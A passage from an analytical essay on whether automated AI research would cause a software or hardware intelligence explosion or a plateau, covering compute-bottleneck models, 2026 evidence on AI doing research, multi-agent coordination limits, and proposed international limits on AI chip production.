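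A rough check on language models gives a similar answer. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year, which is 2.6 doublings of efficiency a year. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, or two doublings a year. If total research effort grew at that pace, r was about 1.3 (2.6 divided by 2), and halving it to account for fixed chips gives 0.65. If effort grew more slowly, r would be higher.

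The historical data therefore fit either outcome. Eth and Davidson conclude that, with hardware held fixed, an explosion is "at least decently likely" unless people prevent it. That seems fair as long as it leaves plenty of room for a fizzle.

### Harder research and cheaper researchers

The best-known evidence for diminishing returns comes from the chip industry. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity in farming and medicine.

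An 18-fold increase in effort is a little over four doublings, and chips went through about 20 doublings in roughly four decades. Each doubling of effort therefore came with nearly five doublings of output, far above the threshold of 1. Chips differ from software, and their designers could not turn a better chip directly into more colleagues, but the example shows that research can become much harder without r falling anywhere near 1.

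Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind reply to Bloom's finding by arguing that people can multiply digital researchers quickly. The chip industry needed decades to train and hire 18 times as many people, whereas an AI company with spare chips could start 18 times as many copies in an afternoon. This is a strong reply if chips are plentiful. If the number of chips is fixed, the company can get this kind of increase only once, by moving chips from other work to research. After that, it can expand its research capacity only by making each copy more productive or able to run on less computing power, and whether it can do so fast enough depends on r.

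Each extra copy may also add less than the last, because researchers working in parallel might have the same idea or wait for the same result. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) therefore treats diminishing returns to parallel labour as a separate parameter, alongside the size of the initial jump, the distance to the limits of software, and r.

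### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as for thinking. If ideas pile up faster than anyone can test them, more thinkers may add little. Economists often describe two such inputs with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. With equal weights, it is:

research = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Research is the pace at which useful work gets done, and both inputs start at 1. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is positive, enough labour can make up for scarce compute. If it is negative, each input holds the other back. When labour grows without limit and ρ is negative, labour^ρ shrinks to zero, leaving:

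maximum speed-up = (½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ)

That is 2 at ρ = −1 and 32 at ρ = −0.2.

| AI labour | Speed-up at ρ = −1 | Speed-up at ρ = −0.2 | Speed-up at ρ = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | Unlimited |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses ρ = −0.2 and also gets a cap of about 30. It quotes Epoch AI's objection that if the inputs are complementary, software can accelerate progress only until compute becomes the bottleneck. Epoch AI adds that it knows of no good estimate of how complementary they are in AI research.

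The cap limits the pace of research, not how good software can get. Once research reached its maximum pace, total effort would grow linearly and software would grow as t^r. Even with r above 1, each doubling would eventually take longer than the last. The explosion would therefore fizzle out, perhaps after a burst at 30 times the old pace.

At ρ = 0, research can still grow without limit as labour increases, but only with the square root of labour. If the number of chips is fixed, this has the same effect as halving r, as Eth and Davidson do when they cut it from 1–4 to 0.5–2.

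The formula is less reliable for very large changes. Applied in 2012 with equal weights and ρ = −0.2, it would have implied that no amount of extra compute could make a fixed research staff more than 32 times faster. The compute available for AI experiments has since grown by around eight orders of magnitude. By that calculation, the last hundredfold increase would have barely helped a staff of the original size, which is hard to believe.

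Researchers can also learn more from each experiment. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AIs doing research with plenty of time to think could find bugs before an experiment started, choose the most informative experiments and stop the rest early. They could also work on prompts and tools, which need little compute to test.

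Training time is another possible bottleneck, because a new generation of AI researchers may take months to train. But a company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, for instance, the company can finish a run in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute as before. If the first run took two months and each later run took 80% as long as the one before, all the runs together would take ten months. In that case, training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it.

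### Whitfill and Wu's estimates

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to measure how easily labour replaces compute at leading AI companies. Its measure of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is 0.5 when ρ is −1, about 0.83 when ρ is −0.2, and 1 when ρ is 0, the boundary where the cap disappears.

If σ is above 1, Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion is the same as r being above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. They find this fairly implausible, because a constant human staff could then have set off an explosion without AI.

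The data cover 27 company-years at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages during that time. If companies increase compute per employee by more than 1% when the price of compute relative to wages falls by 1%, σ is above 1 and compute and labor are substitutes.

This approach gives σ = 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. But experiments on small models may reveal little about large ones, and leading models have grown enormously. Whitfill and Wu therefore re-estimated σ using the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its leading model as the input. This gives σ = −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would be useless without more large experiments.

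The gap between these results comes mostly from what counts as compute, and we cannot tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. In the version with large experiments, this assumption keeps the number of experiments constant, so the data can hardly show how companies respond when it changes. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

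The more optimistic estimate is fragile too, since σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the boundary of 1, though not significantly so. This might not matter much. With equal weights, σ = 0.89 caps research at around 300 times today's pace, far more than needed to get past a mildly superhuman plateau.

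Readers of an earlier version raised another objection. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so AI that improves algorithms increases the supply of both experiments and researchers. If both inputs grow together, neither becomes a bottleneck, and the threshold returns to r = 1. The objection fails if companies use every gain in efficiency to make their leading models bigger, since experiments near the frontier then still need as much compute. But a company could stop enlarging its models for a while and run more and more experiments on models of the same ability. The objection holds in that case, although what researchers learn at one scale might not apply at the next.

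It is also risky to extrapolate from companies that each employed at most a few thousand people to one with millions of AI researchers. σ might fall as labour becomes abundant and the easiest ways of saving compute run out.

### Evidence from 2026

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. People still set the priorities and judged the results, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

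OpenAI reported in a November update that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed, so part of the increase may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

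These numbers favour a speed-up, because the loop cannot start until AI can do most of the research, and AI is quickly approaching that point. They are much weaker evidence about r, because even if AI could do all of the research, each improvement might be harder to get than the last.

The failures are more informative about bottlenecks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for model-serving software. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and calls compute another "gating factor" that may become more important.

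If AI did nine tenths of the research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this limit by separating two kinds of progress. Gains in efficiency provide more AI labour for the tasks AI can already do, while gains in capability shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. The model leaves out compute bottlenecks, so it can identify conditions for an explosion but cannot show that hardware would allow one.

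Coming up with good research ideas is an important test because it has long looked like one of the tasks that would stay human. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent helped generate key insights for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about the agents' poor research judgement. This is modest evidence for a speed-up, because it suggests the human share of the work is shrinking even where AI is weak.

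In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. This is evidence for a speed-up, because software can evidently deliver large gains without ever-larger training runs. It also weakens the case for counting only huge experiments. If leading models keep using roughly the same training compute, experiments close to their size will not keep needing more.

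However, Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The algorithms that produced those gains came from companies whose total compute was growing quickly, and who used much of it for experiments. In several fields, software has improved about as fast as the hardware researchers used, which would be an odd coincidence if hardware contributed little. This part of Kaplan's account supports the view that AI research done by AI would fizzle out if the supply of chips stayed fixed.

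A direct comparison of AI and human research also points that way. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement for the same money. Below that budget the agent achieves more than the human, and above it less. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the early results as underwhelming on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. An agent that finds the cheap improvements and then no more would be a small-scale example of a fizzle, but newer models could change the result.

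The strongest evidence of actual acceleration is METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and the acceleration is much less clear from its publicly released models alone.

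A doubling in the pace of research is evidence for a speed-up in the near term, but a loop with r = 0.7 would also begin with a jump as AI took over more of the work. Telling a lasting speed-up from one that fizzles out requires checking whether each doubling of software takes more or less time than the last while compute stays constant. No leading AI company has kept its compute constant, so this test has not yet happened.

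## How more and better chips could restart progress

The software feedback loop runs on a fixed stock of chips. If it stalls, AI could still help design better chips and build more of them, and the extra computing power might restart progress. A hardware takeoff is rapid, accelerating AI progress that depends on AI doing one or both of those jobs.

The term "hardware takeoff" covers two of the scenarios in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill. In an "AI-technology" explosion, AI improves both software and chip technology, while people still build and run the factories. In a "full-stack" explosion, AI and robots take over the factories too. Growth in the chip supply under human management could also end a plateau, though more slowly. It doesn't count as a hardware takeoff, because nothing in it makes each doubling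 quicker than the last.

### The two chip loops

The chip-technology loop has four steps:

1. AI takes over the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them.
2. The same number of factories then turns out more powerful chips.
3. AI companies train and run their systems on these chips, which gives them more AI researchers, better ones, or both.
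4. Those researchers design the next generation of chips.

Training a new model takes about three months. Fitting new technology into a chip factory also takes months, and printing a useful stock of chips takes many more. The delay depends on the kind of advance. A factory can often start printing a new Nvidia design immediately. If the advance is an improved printing machine, ASML has to build it and the factory has to install it before it can print any chips. A reader commenting on the online version, *Three types of intelligence explosion*, pointed out that such advances often require new factories, which would stretch the delay to years.

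In the chip-production loop, AI and robots mine the raw materials and build and operate the chip factories. More factories make more chips, which companies use to train and run more AI. The AI then designs better robots, which build factories faster. This loop has the longest delay because a new chip factory takes years to build.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room to increase effective compute |
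| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Months | About 50% | 12 to 13 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | Many months | About 65% | About 6 factors of ten |
| Chip production | Years | About 80% | About 5 factors of ten on Earth, 9 more with all the sun's energy |

Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and the percentages leave out human obstacles such as regulation. It expects AI to take over software first, then chip technology and finally chip production. AI companies can generate their own data about software work, whereas specialists in the chip industry pass on much of their knowledge to one another on the job. Chip researchers also have to test their ideas in the physical world.

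### Why hardware could succeed where software fizzles

Each loop has its own value of r, the number of times its output doubles when the total effort put into it doubles. Effective compute is software multiplied by hardware, so if effort doubles in both fields, the doublings add up:

r (combined) = r (software) + r (chip technology)

If r is 0.7, progress from software alone would fizzle out. But if chip technology added even 0.5, the combined value would be 1.2, which is above 1, so progress would accelerate. Forethought estimates about a 75% chance that software and chip technology together would cause acceleration, rising to about 90% once robots run the factories.

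Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, estimate r for chip technology. Historically, computing power per dollar has doubled about five times for each doubling of total inputs to hardware research. Thinking makes up perhaps 60% of those inputs, which brings r down to 3. They then double it to 6, because better hardware allows companies to train more capable models as well as run more of them. They lower this to about 4 because the easiest discoveries come first. Finally, they lower it by an unspecified amount because experts think current chip technology is approaching its limits. They conclude that r is still comfortably above 1.

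The doubling from 3 to 6 matters most for the plateau forecast. It depends on extra compute making each system more capable, which a ceiling would rule out. Without the doubling, the same steps lead to about 2 instead of 4. On these numbers, the loop would still accelerate if every AI system stayed mildly superhuman, but with less margin for error. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that both chip loops weaken if extra compute does not increase intelligence, and that all three loops weaken if extra intelligence does little for research.

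For chip production, r starts near 1, since twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. Better robot designs raise r, and it falls as raw materials become harder to extract.

In what Forethought calls the bumpy scenario, a rapid software explosion raises effective compute about a thousandfold and then slows. The hardware loops take over later, starting somewhat slowly and eventually becoming extremely fast. People living between the two phases would see what looked like a plateau, but it would be temporary. Forethought says there has been relatively little strategic thinking about scenarios in which significantly superhuman AI arrives only after long delays and industrial expansion.

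### Better systems, or only more of them

If the computing power of the world's AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, roughly the recent pace of chip sales, it increases tenfold in 2.5 years and a hundredfold in five. How this would affect a plateau depends on why progress stopped.

If compute had been scarce, larger training runs would make each system more capable. If each equal step in ability again takes ten times as much effective compute, chips alone would advance the leading systems by one step every 2.5 years, a little over a third of the pace before the plateau.

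If a ceiling had stopped progress, larger training runs would achieve little, but companies could still use the chips to run more copies of their existing systems or to run each copy faster. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute has been growing tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, there could be ten billion AI instances for every one running today, which is more than the number of people alive. They also cite an estimate by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that the AI "population" could grow about 25-fold a year. The table starts from an assumed one million copies.

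| Yearly growth in copies | After one year | After three years | After five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5-fold (chips only) | 2.5 million | 16 million | 98 million |
| 10-fold | 10 million | 1 billion | 100 billion |
| 25-fold | 25 million | 16 billion | 10 trillion |

The two higher rates require software to keep needing less compute to run. They also depend on spending that may not continue, so I would not extrapolate them for five years. But even the lowest rate gives almost 100 million copies.

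### Whether many capped systems add up to superintelligence

DeepMind's definition of superintelligence takes as its threshold what tens of thousands of experts could achieve by working together for ten years. In that time, 50,000 experts would do 500,000 years of work. A million AI systems that each worked at the speed of one expert would do as much in six months, and 100 million would need less than two days. That would be more than enough labour if the work of separate systems could simply be added together.

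Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster, would amount to superintelligence. They also say it is an open question which kinds of problems such groups could solve. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), doubts that swarms of agents will bring dramatic gains.

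Coordination is already a problem for much smaller teams. *Silo-Bench* (2026) compares teams of agents with a single agent that receives all the information at once. It measures the loss from coordination as follows:

coordination cost = 1 − (team's success rate / single agent's success rate)

With two agents, the loss was already 15% to 49%. With 50 agents, it was 80% to 100% on the two harder levels of the test. The agents collected the information they needed but failed to combine it. They also communicated more sparsely as teams grew, although larger teams needed more communication.

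These results are evidence against the idea that running more copies would be enough to produce a superintelligence. However, the test uses problems small enough for one agent to solve alone, so dividing the work clearly adds overhead and brings little benefit. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. Performance fell by as much as 70% when independent agents worked on sequential planning tasks, but a team with a central coordinator did better than a single agent on structured financial analysis. These benchmarks include little of the work that large organisations exist to do, which is work no individual could finish.

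Better organisation can reduce the overhead of coordinating agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can use another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but struggle as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that adding agents made each one more efficient at first but later brought diminishing returns. It suggests that structured coordination can delay this decline.

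Some remedies resemble ordinary management. At Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, worker agents can flag a file that has become too large. The system then blocks further changes to the file until another agent has split it up. An agent may also deliberately break shared code if it leaves a comment explaining why, so that other agents can adapt their work when they run into the resulting errors.

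Developers also have a reason to train agents to work together. An agent that does five independent subtasks in a row reaches the fifth with its working memory full of material from the first four. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* explains that separate agents avoid this waste, though the cost of running them is a reason to use fewer. AI organisations might eventually coordinate better than human ones. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AI chief executive that can talk to every employee, which would make many layers of management unnecessary.

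Sameness is a different problem, because a million copies of one system may make the same mistake. Suppose each copy estimates some quantity with an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of c. Averaging n estimates gives:

variance of the average = σ² × (c + (1 − c)/n)

As n grows, only the second term vanishes, so more chips cannot remove the first. If c is 0.5, the average of a million copies is about as accurate as the average of two independent experts, each as skilled as one copy.

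This limits pooled judgement much more than divided labour. A million copies could still check a million different drug candidates. Companies could also make their systems more varied by training some on different simulated experience and then copying the resulting specialists. Genewein and colleagues describe this possibility but note that specialisation among today's agents is often superficial, with little more than different instructions for the same model. They do not know how much a group of near-identical systems can gain from working together.

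Some work cannot be done in parallel. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) represents a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it depends on are finished. Many agents can work at the same time on steps that are ready. If a project has 1,000 one-day steps and the longest chain of dependent steps contains 100 of them, one agent needs 1,000 days. A million agents still need at least 100 days, so the speed-up is at most tenfold.

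AI research is often sequential, since the result of one experiment suggests the next. Better chips can run copies of an AI faster, which would shorten the steps spent thinking. Faster copies would help much less with steps spent waiting for cells to grow or for a factory to finish a test chip.

I suspect that 100 million well-organised systems, each slightly better than the best experts, would outperform any human organisation at programming, formal mathematics and other work that is easy to divide and check. They might not in fields that depend on a long chain of experiments or a rare new idea. That would fall short of the DeepMind definition, which covers virtually every field, but it would still be very different from the mild plateau that forecasters imagine.

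A hardware takeoff could start before this question is settled. Human organisations already design chips and build factories, so capped systems that could do the same work would be enough to start both chip loops.

### What AI-run factories and robots would change

Building another factory is of limited use today if nobody is available to staff it. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast an economy fully automated by robots could reproduce itself if it put its output into more machines, energy and factories. He uses US government tables that record what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017, along with the equipment and buildings each industry needs.

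Physical output would double roughly every year by this calculation, or in well under two years with construction delays included. The calculation assumes no new technology and no superintelligence, so it fits a world where AI capabilities are capped. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

A doubling every year is slower than the recent growth of AI chips, which have been doubling their computing power about every nine months. Robots would therefore mainly let chip growth continue, and would not necessarily speed it up at first. Once AI's share of the economy stopped rising, chip production could grow only as fast as the economy that supplied it.

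If an automated economy doubled every year and chips improved 1.5-fold a year, AI computing power could triple each year with a constant share of output spent on it. A hundredfold increase would take a little over four years, or about six if the economy took two years to double. Robots could thus keep computing power growing at close to today's pace long after an ordinary economy would have run out of the money and workers to do so.

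In Binder's projection, total production would at first take several years to double, because today's economy has few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools needed to make more. Investors would bid up the price of machinery and construction work, and factories might temporarily hire more people. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

The incentive to begin is strong, though. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces $30 an hour of human labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, if we ignore its running costs. Even if robots could not do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people.

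Binder's estimate is probably more informative about industry as a whole than about chips. A chip factory needs some of the most complex machines in the world, and a robot that can build houses might be unable to build them. His tables also describe industries that use human workers. New production methods could speed up growth, while hard-to-reach materials could slow it.

Forethought speculates that effective compute could eventually double in about a day. One of its reasons is that fruit flies, brains included, can double their numbers in days. This shows that some kinds of computing machinery can be reproduced very quickly, but a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software, so the example is weak evidence of how fast chip factories will get.

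### What could hold hardware back without a treaty

**Physical limits of chips.** *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites an estimate that current chip technology could become about 200 times as energy-efficient. If efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year, as computing power per dollar has, chips will reach that limit in about 13 years. AIs that design chips could reach it sooner.

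New technology could go further. Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information, which allows at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. Davidson and colleagues assume ten erasures for each arithmetic operation:

3 × 10²⁰ / 10 = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule

Chips reached about 10¹³ when this limit was calculated, so the limit is three million times as high. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle exceed it. Chips might also become cheaper to manufacture without becoming more energy-efficient. Physics is therefore unlikely to prevent a hardware takeoff in its first decade, though the end of current chip technology could cause a long pause if no replacement were ready. Even then, factories could keep making more of the best available chips.

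Slow factory construction would hold back a full-stack takeoff from the start. The first AI-run factories would depend on buildings, tools and suppliers that took people years to establish, and concrete would still take time to set, however good the design. I expect this to delay the takeoff by two to five years after AI and robots can do the work. Computing power would still grow in the meantime, because existing factories would keep adding to the stock of chips. The delay would also shrink as robots gained experience and the construction industry grew.

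Electricity could become a serious constraint before chip physics does. Davidson and colleagues estimated that AI used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and thought its share could rise to between 10% and 30%. The first estimate is now out of date, since running every AI chip sold as of 2025 would take 30 gigawatts, which is close to 1% of the world's average electricity output.

If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year while energy efficiency improves 1.5-fold, AI's electricity use grows about 1.7-fold a year. Starting from 1% of total electricity use, AI would reach 10% in about four and a half years and 30% in under seven. The chips' combined computing power would be roughly 60 times its 2025 level when AI reached 10%, and 450 times when it reached 30%.

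After that, growth would depend on new power plants. If the electricity supply grew 3% a year and AI's share stayed constant, better efficiency would still increase computing power about 1.5-fold a year, or tenfold in a little over five years. If robots doubled the supply in four years, as in Binder's projection, the tenfold increase would take about four years. Limited energy could keep growth steady and prevent a takeoff while people built the power plants, but probably not once robots built them. Davidson and colleagues estimate that solar power on Earth could provide about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures.

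**Falling returns on investment.** A ceiling would first reduce investment in the largest training runs, because nobody would pay ten times as much for a barely better model. Chips for running existing models might remain profitable for much longer. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that running costs fall at least fourfold a year. If prices fell as fast, customers would have to buy at least four times as much AI work every year just to keep the industry's revenue constant.

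Demand could fail to keep up for a while, especially for office work. Demand for physical goods has more room to grow, since Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output. Governments might also pay for factories that private investors would not. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start brings four times the production, including of weapons. Weak returns could delay a hardware takeoff for several years after a crash, but I would not count on them to delay it for decades.

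A ceiling that more compute cannot lift could last indefinitely, but it might belong to one way of building AI rather than to AI in general. Genewein and colleagues point out that the assumptions built into a system help it learn efficiently but can also limit what it can ever learn. More compute does not remove such a limit, so researchers have to find a different design. Extra chips would help them look for one by letting them run more experiments and more AI researchers.

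If no better design existed, each system would stay mildly superhuman however many chips its owner bought. The number of systems could still grow, and the organisations they formed could become more capable. Extra hardware would make no difference to what AI could achieve only if those organisations' abilities were limited too. The supply of chips could then grow as fast as factories and power plants allowed, making AI cheaper and more common but no more capable.

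## What an international limit on chips would have to do

If neither physics nor weak demand holds hardware back, governments would have to prevent a hardware takeoff by slowing the design of better chips, the construction of more chip factories, or both. Existing proposals aim mainly to keep companies from training more capable models. Parts of them would also slow hardware, but the limit on chip production is optional in the most detailed proposal.

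### Why one country could not do it alone

When one country stops making AI chips, its customers can turn to another. Suppose the world's output of AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, and countries that produce half of it stop. If the others keep growing at the same rate, world output returns to its old level in about nine months. If the countries that stop produce 90% of the output, the recovery takes two and a half years.

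A country that controls a bottleneck could do more. The most advanced chip factories need machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The Netherlands could delay new factories almost everywhere by blocking exports of these machines. But other governments would then have a strong reason to pay for a substitute, and China already makes some AI chips of its own.

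Pausing AI development in one country would not gain much time either. The most detailed draft of an international agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligence. That draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, a company in a third country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

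### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

New AI chips would be easier to limit than new algorithms, which anyone can copy in seconds, because the chips come from one of the most concentrated industries in the world. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Most AI chips use versions of a single TSMC manufacturing process that probably only two or three plants can run. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could therefore track most new AI chips by watching a small number of factories.

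Large clusters of chips are also visible because they use so much power. Nvidia's H100, which Scher and colleagues use as their unit of computing capacity, draws about 700 watts. A data centre with 100,000 of them draws 70 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 60,000 American homes. Scher and colleagues consider sites of that size hard to hide, and think intelligence services could probably find sites a tenth as large. Small clusters are much harder to find.

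Chip production may be easier to monitor than AI research, even though it involves far more people. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The main AI hardware companies employ about a million people. But a few researchers with ordinary computers could discover a better way to build AI. Governments could monitor the chip companies without monitoring each employee, because a few engineers cannot build a chip factory on their own.

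### The MIRI draft agreement

MIRI's draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and make up its first Executive Council. The council would act only by consensus, so either country could veto a decision. A technical body under the council would track chips, oversee inspections and propose changes to the limits.

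Taiwan is a special problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips but has a disputed status. Scher and colleagues suggest following the precedent of nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The limits on training depend on the number of operations:

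- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Smaller runs need no approval.

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. These limits are strict even by 2025 standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art that August, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

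The draft would also give each country 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and place it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. This threshold fits the limits on training, since 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

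Inspectors would monitor new chips from the factory until they were in a declared facility. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Member countries could usually sell chips to one another, but they would need the council's consent to sell chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making chips for much longer. The agreement would normally forbid members to sell chips or equipment to countries outside it.

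The draft also restricts research. Scientists could not work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on more powerful or efficient AI chips, or on better ways to manufacture them, except where the technical body allowed it under supervision. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

Because the leading countries do not trust each other, a large part of the draft is about verification. Inspectors would visit the declared facilities, install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to check the declarations. If they could not tell what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Governments would also use their own intelligence services, interview researchers and protect whistleblowers.

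Much of this has precedents in nuclear oversight. The International Atomic Energy Agency already collects data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 other sensors, and American nuclear plants have resident government inspectors. Checks built into the chips might eventually replace some on-site inspections, but reliable versions could take two to five years to develop.

### Which provisions would slow hardware

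Only some of these provisions would slow a hardware takeoff. The others limit training or software, or give governments information they would need to limit hardware.

| Provision | What it limits directly | Effect on hardware growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FLOP limits | Size of training runs | None, apart from lower demand for chips |
| Registration and concentration | Where chips are | None, but it gives a count of existing chips |
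| Monitoring of chip factories | Untracked production | Makes a cap on production enforceable |
| Control of equipment sales | Spread of chip factories | Slows construction in new places |
| Optional cap on yearly output | Number of new chips | Direct |
| Checks on chip use | What chips do | None, unless they cover AI that designs chips |
| Ban on algorithm research | Software progress | None |
| Ban on chip research | Better designs and manufacturing | Direct |

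The research ban targets the chip-technology loop, in which AI designs better chips. But enforcing it would require checking what existing AI systems are working on, which Scher and colleagues say is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. In August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much.

That judgement is now out of date, since OpenAI's agents complete almost half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff give them. Mildly superhuman systems could do far more. Scher and colleagues intend their agreement to take effect before AI can automate AI research, and they acknowledge that a later agreement would also have to control what trained models do. An agreement to keep AI on the plateau would take effect after that point, so it would need those controls too.

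The chip-production loop, in which AI and robots build more factories, faces fewer restrictions. The draft leaves applications such as industrial automation and robots for specific tasks unrestricted. Robots could therefore take over mining, construction and power generation, with only the production of chips and chip-making equipment under control. The main barrier would be the cap on chip production, which the council may impose but does not have to. Scher and colleagues want chip production to continue because they think the benefits are large and monitoring can contain the dangers.

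They say such a cap should allow factories to replace ageing chips and expand modestly. This would still require a large cut in production. At 2.5-fold yearly growth, chips made in the past year are about 60% of the stock, while those made five years ago are only about 1.5%. If chips last five years, factories would need to replace only that 1.5% in the first year, which is about a fortieth of what they made in the past year. Even if they made twice as many chips as they needed for replacement, output would fall by about 95%.

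Freezing production at its current level would be easier to negotiate but much weaker. Factories would add 60% of the original stock every year, and after five years all the working chips would date from the freeze:

5 × 0.6 = 3 times the original stock

The stock would then stop growing because old chips would wear out as fast as new ones arrived. If each step in ability takes ten times the compute, tripling the stock adds about half a step. Without the freeze, five years of growth would add about two steps. So even a loose cap would make a large difference, provided chips did not also improve.

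### The compute pause button

A few months before MIRI's draft, a group of mostly independent researchers proposed a "compute pause button", a set of controls that would let governments stop large training runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sorts these controls into three kinds. Technical controls are built into the hardware, such as a mechanism that stops a chip from working unless an authority renews its licence. Traceability controls include a worldwide register of chip production and identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power. Regulatory controls include export rules and production quotas.

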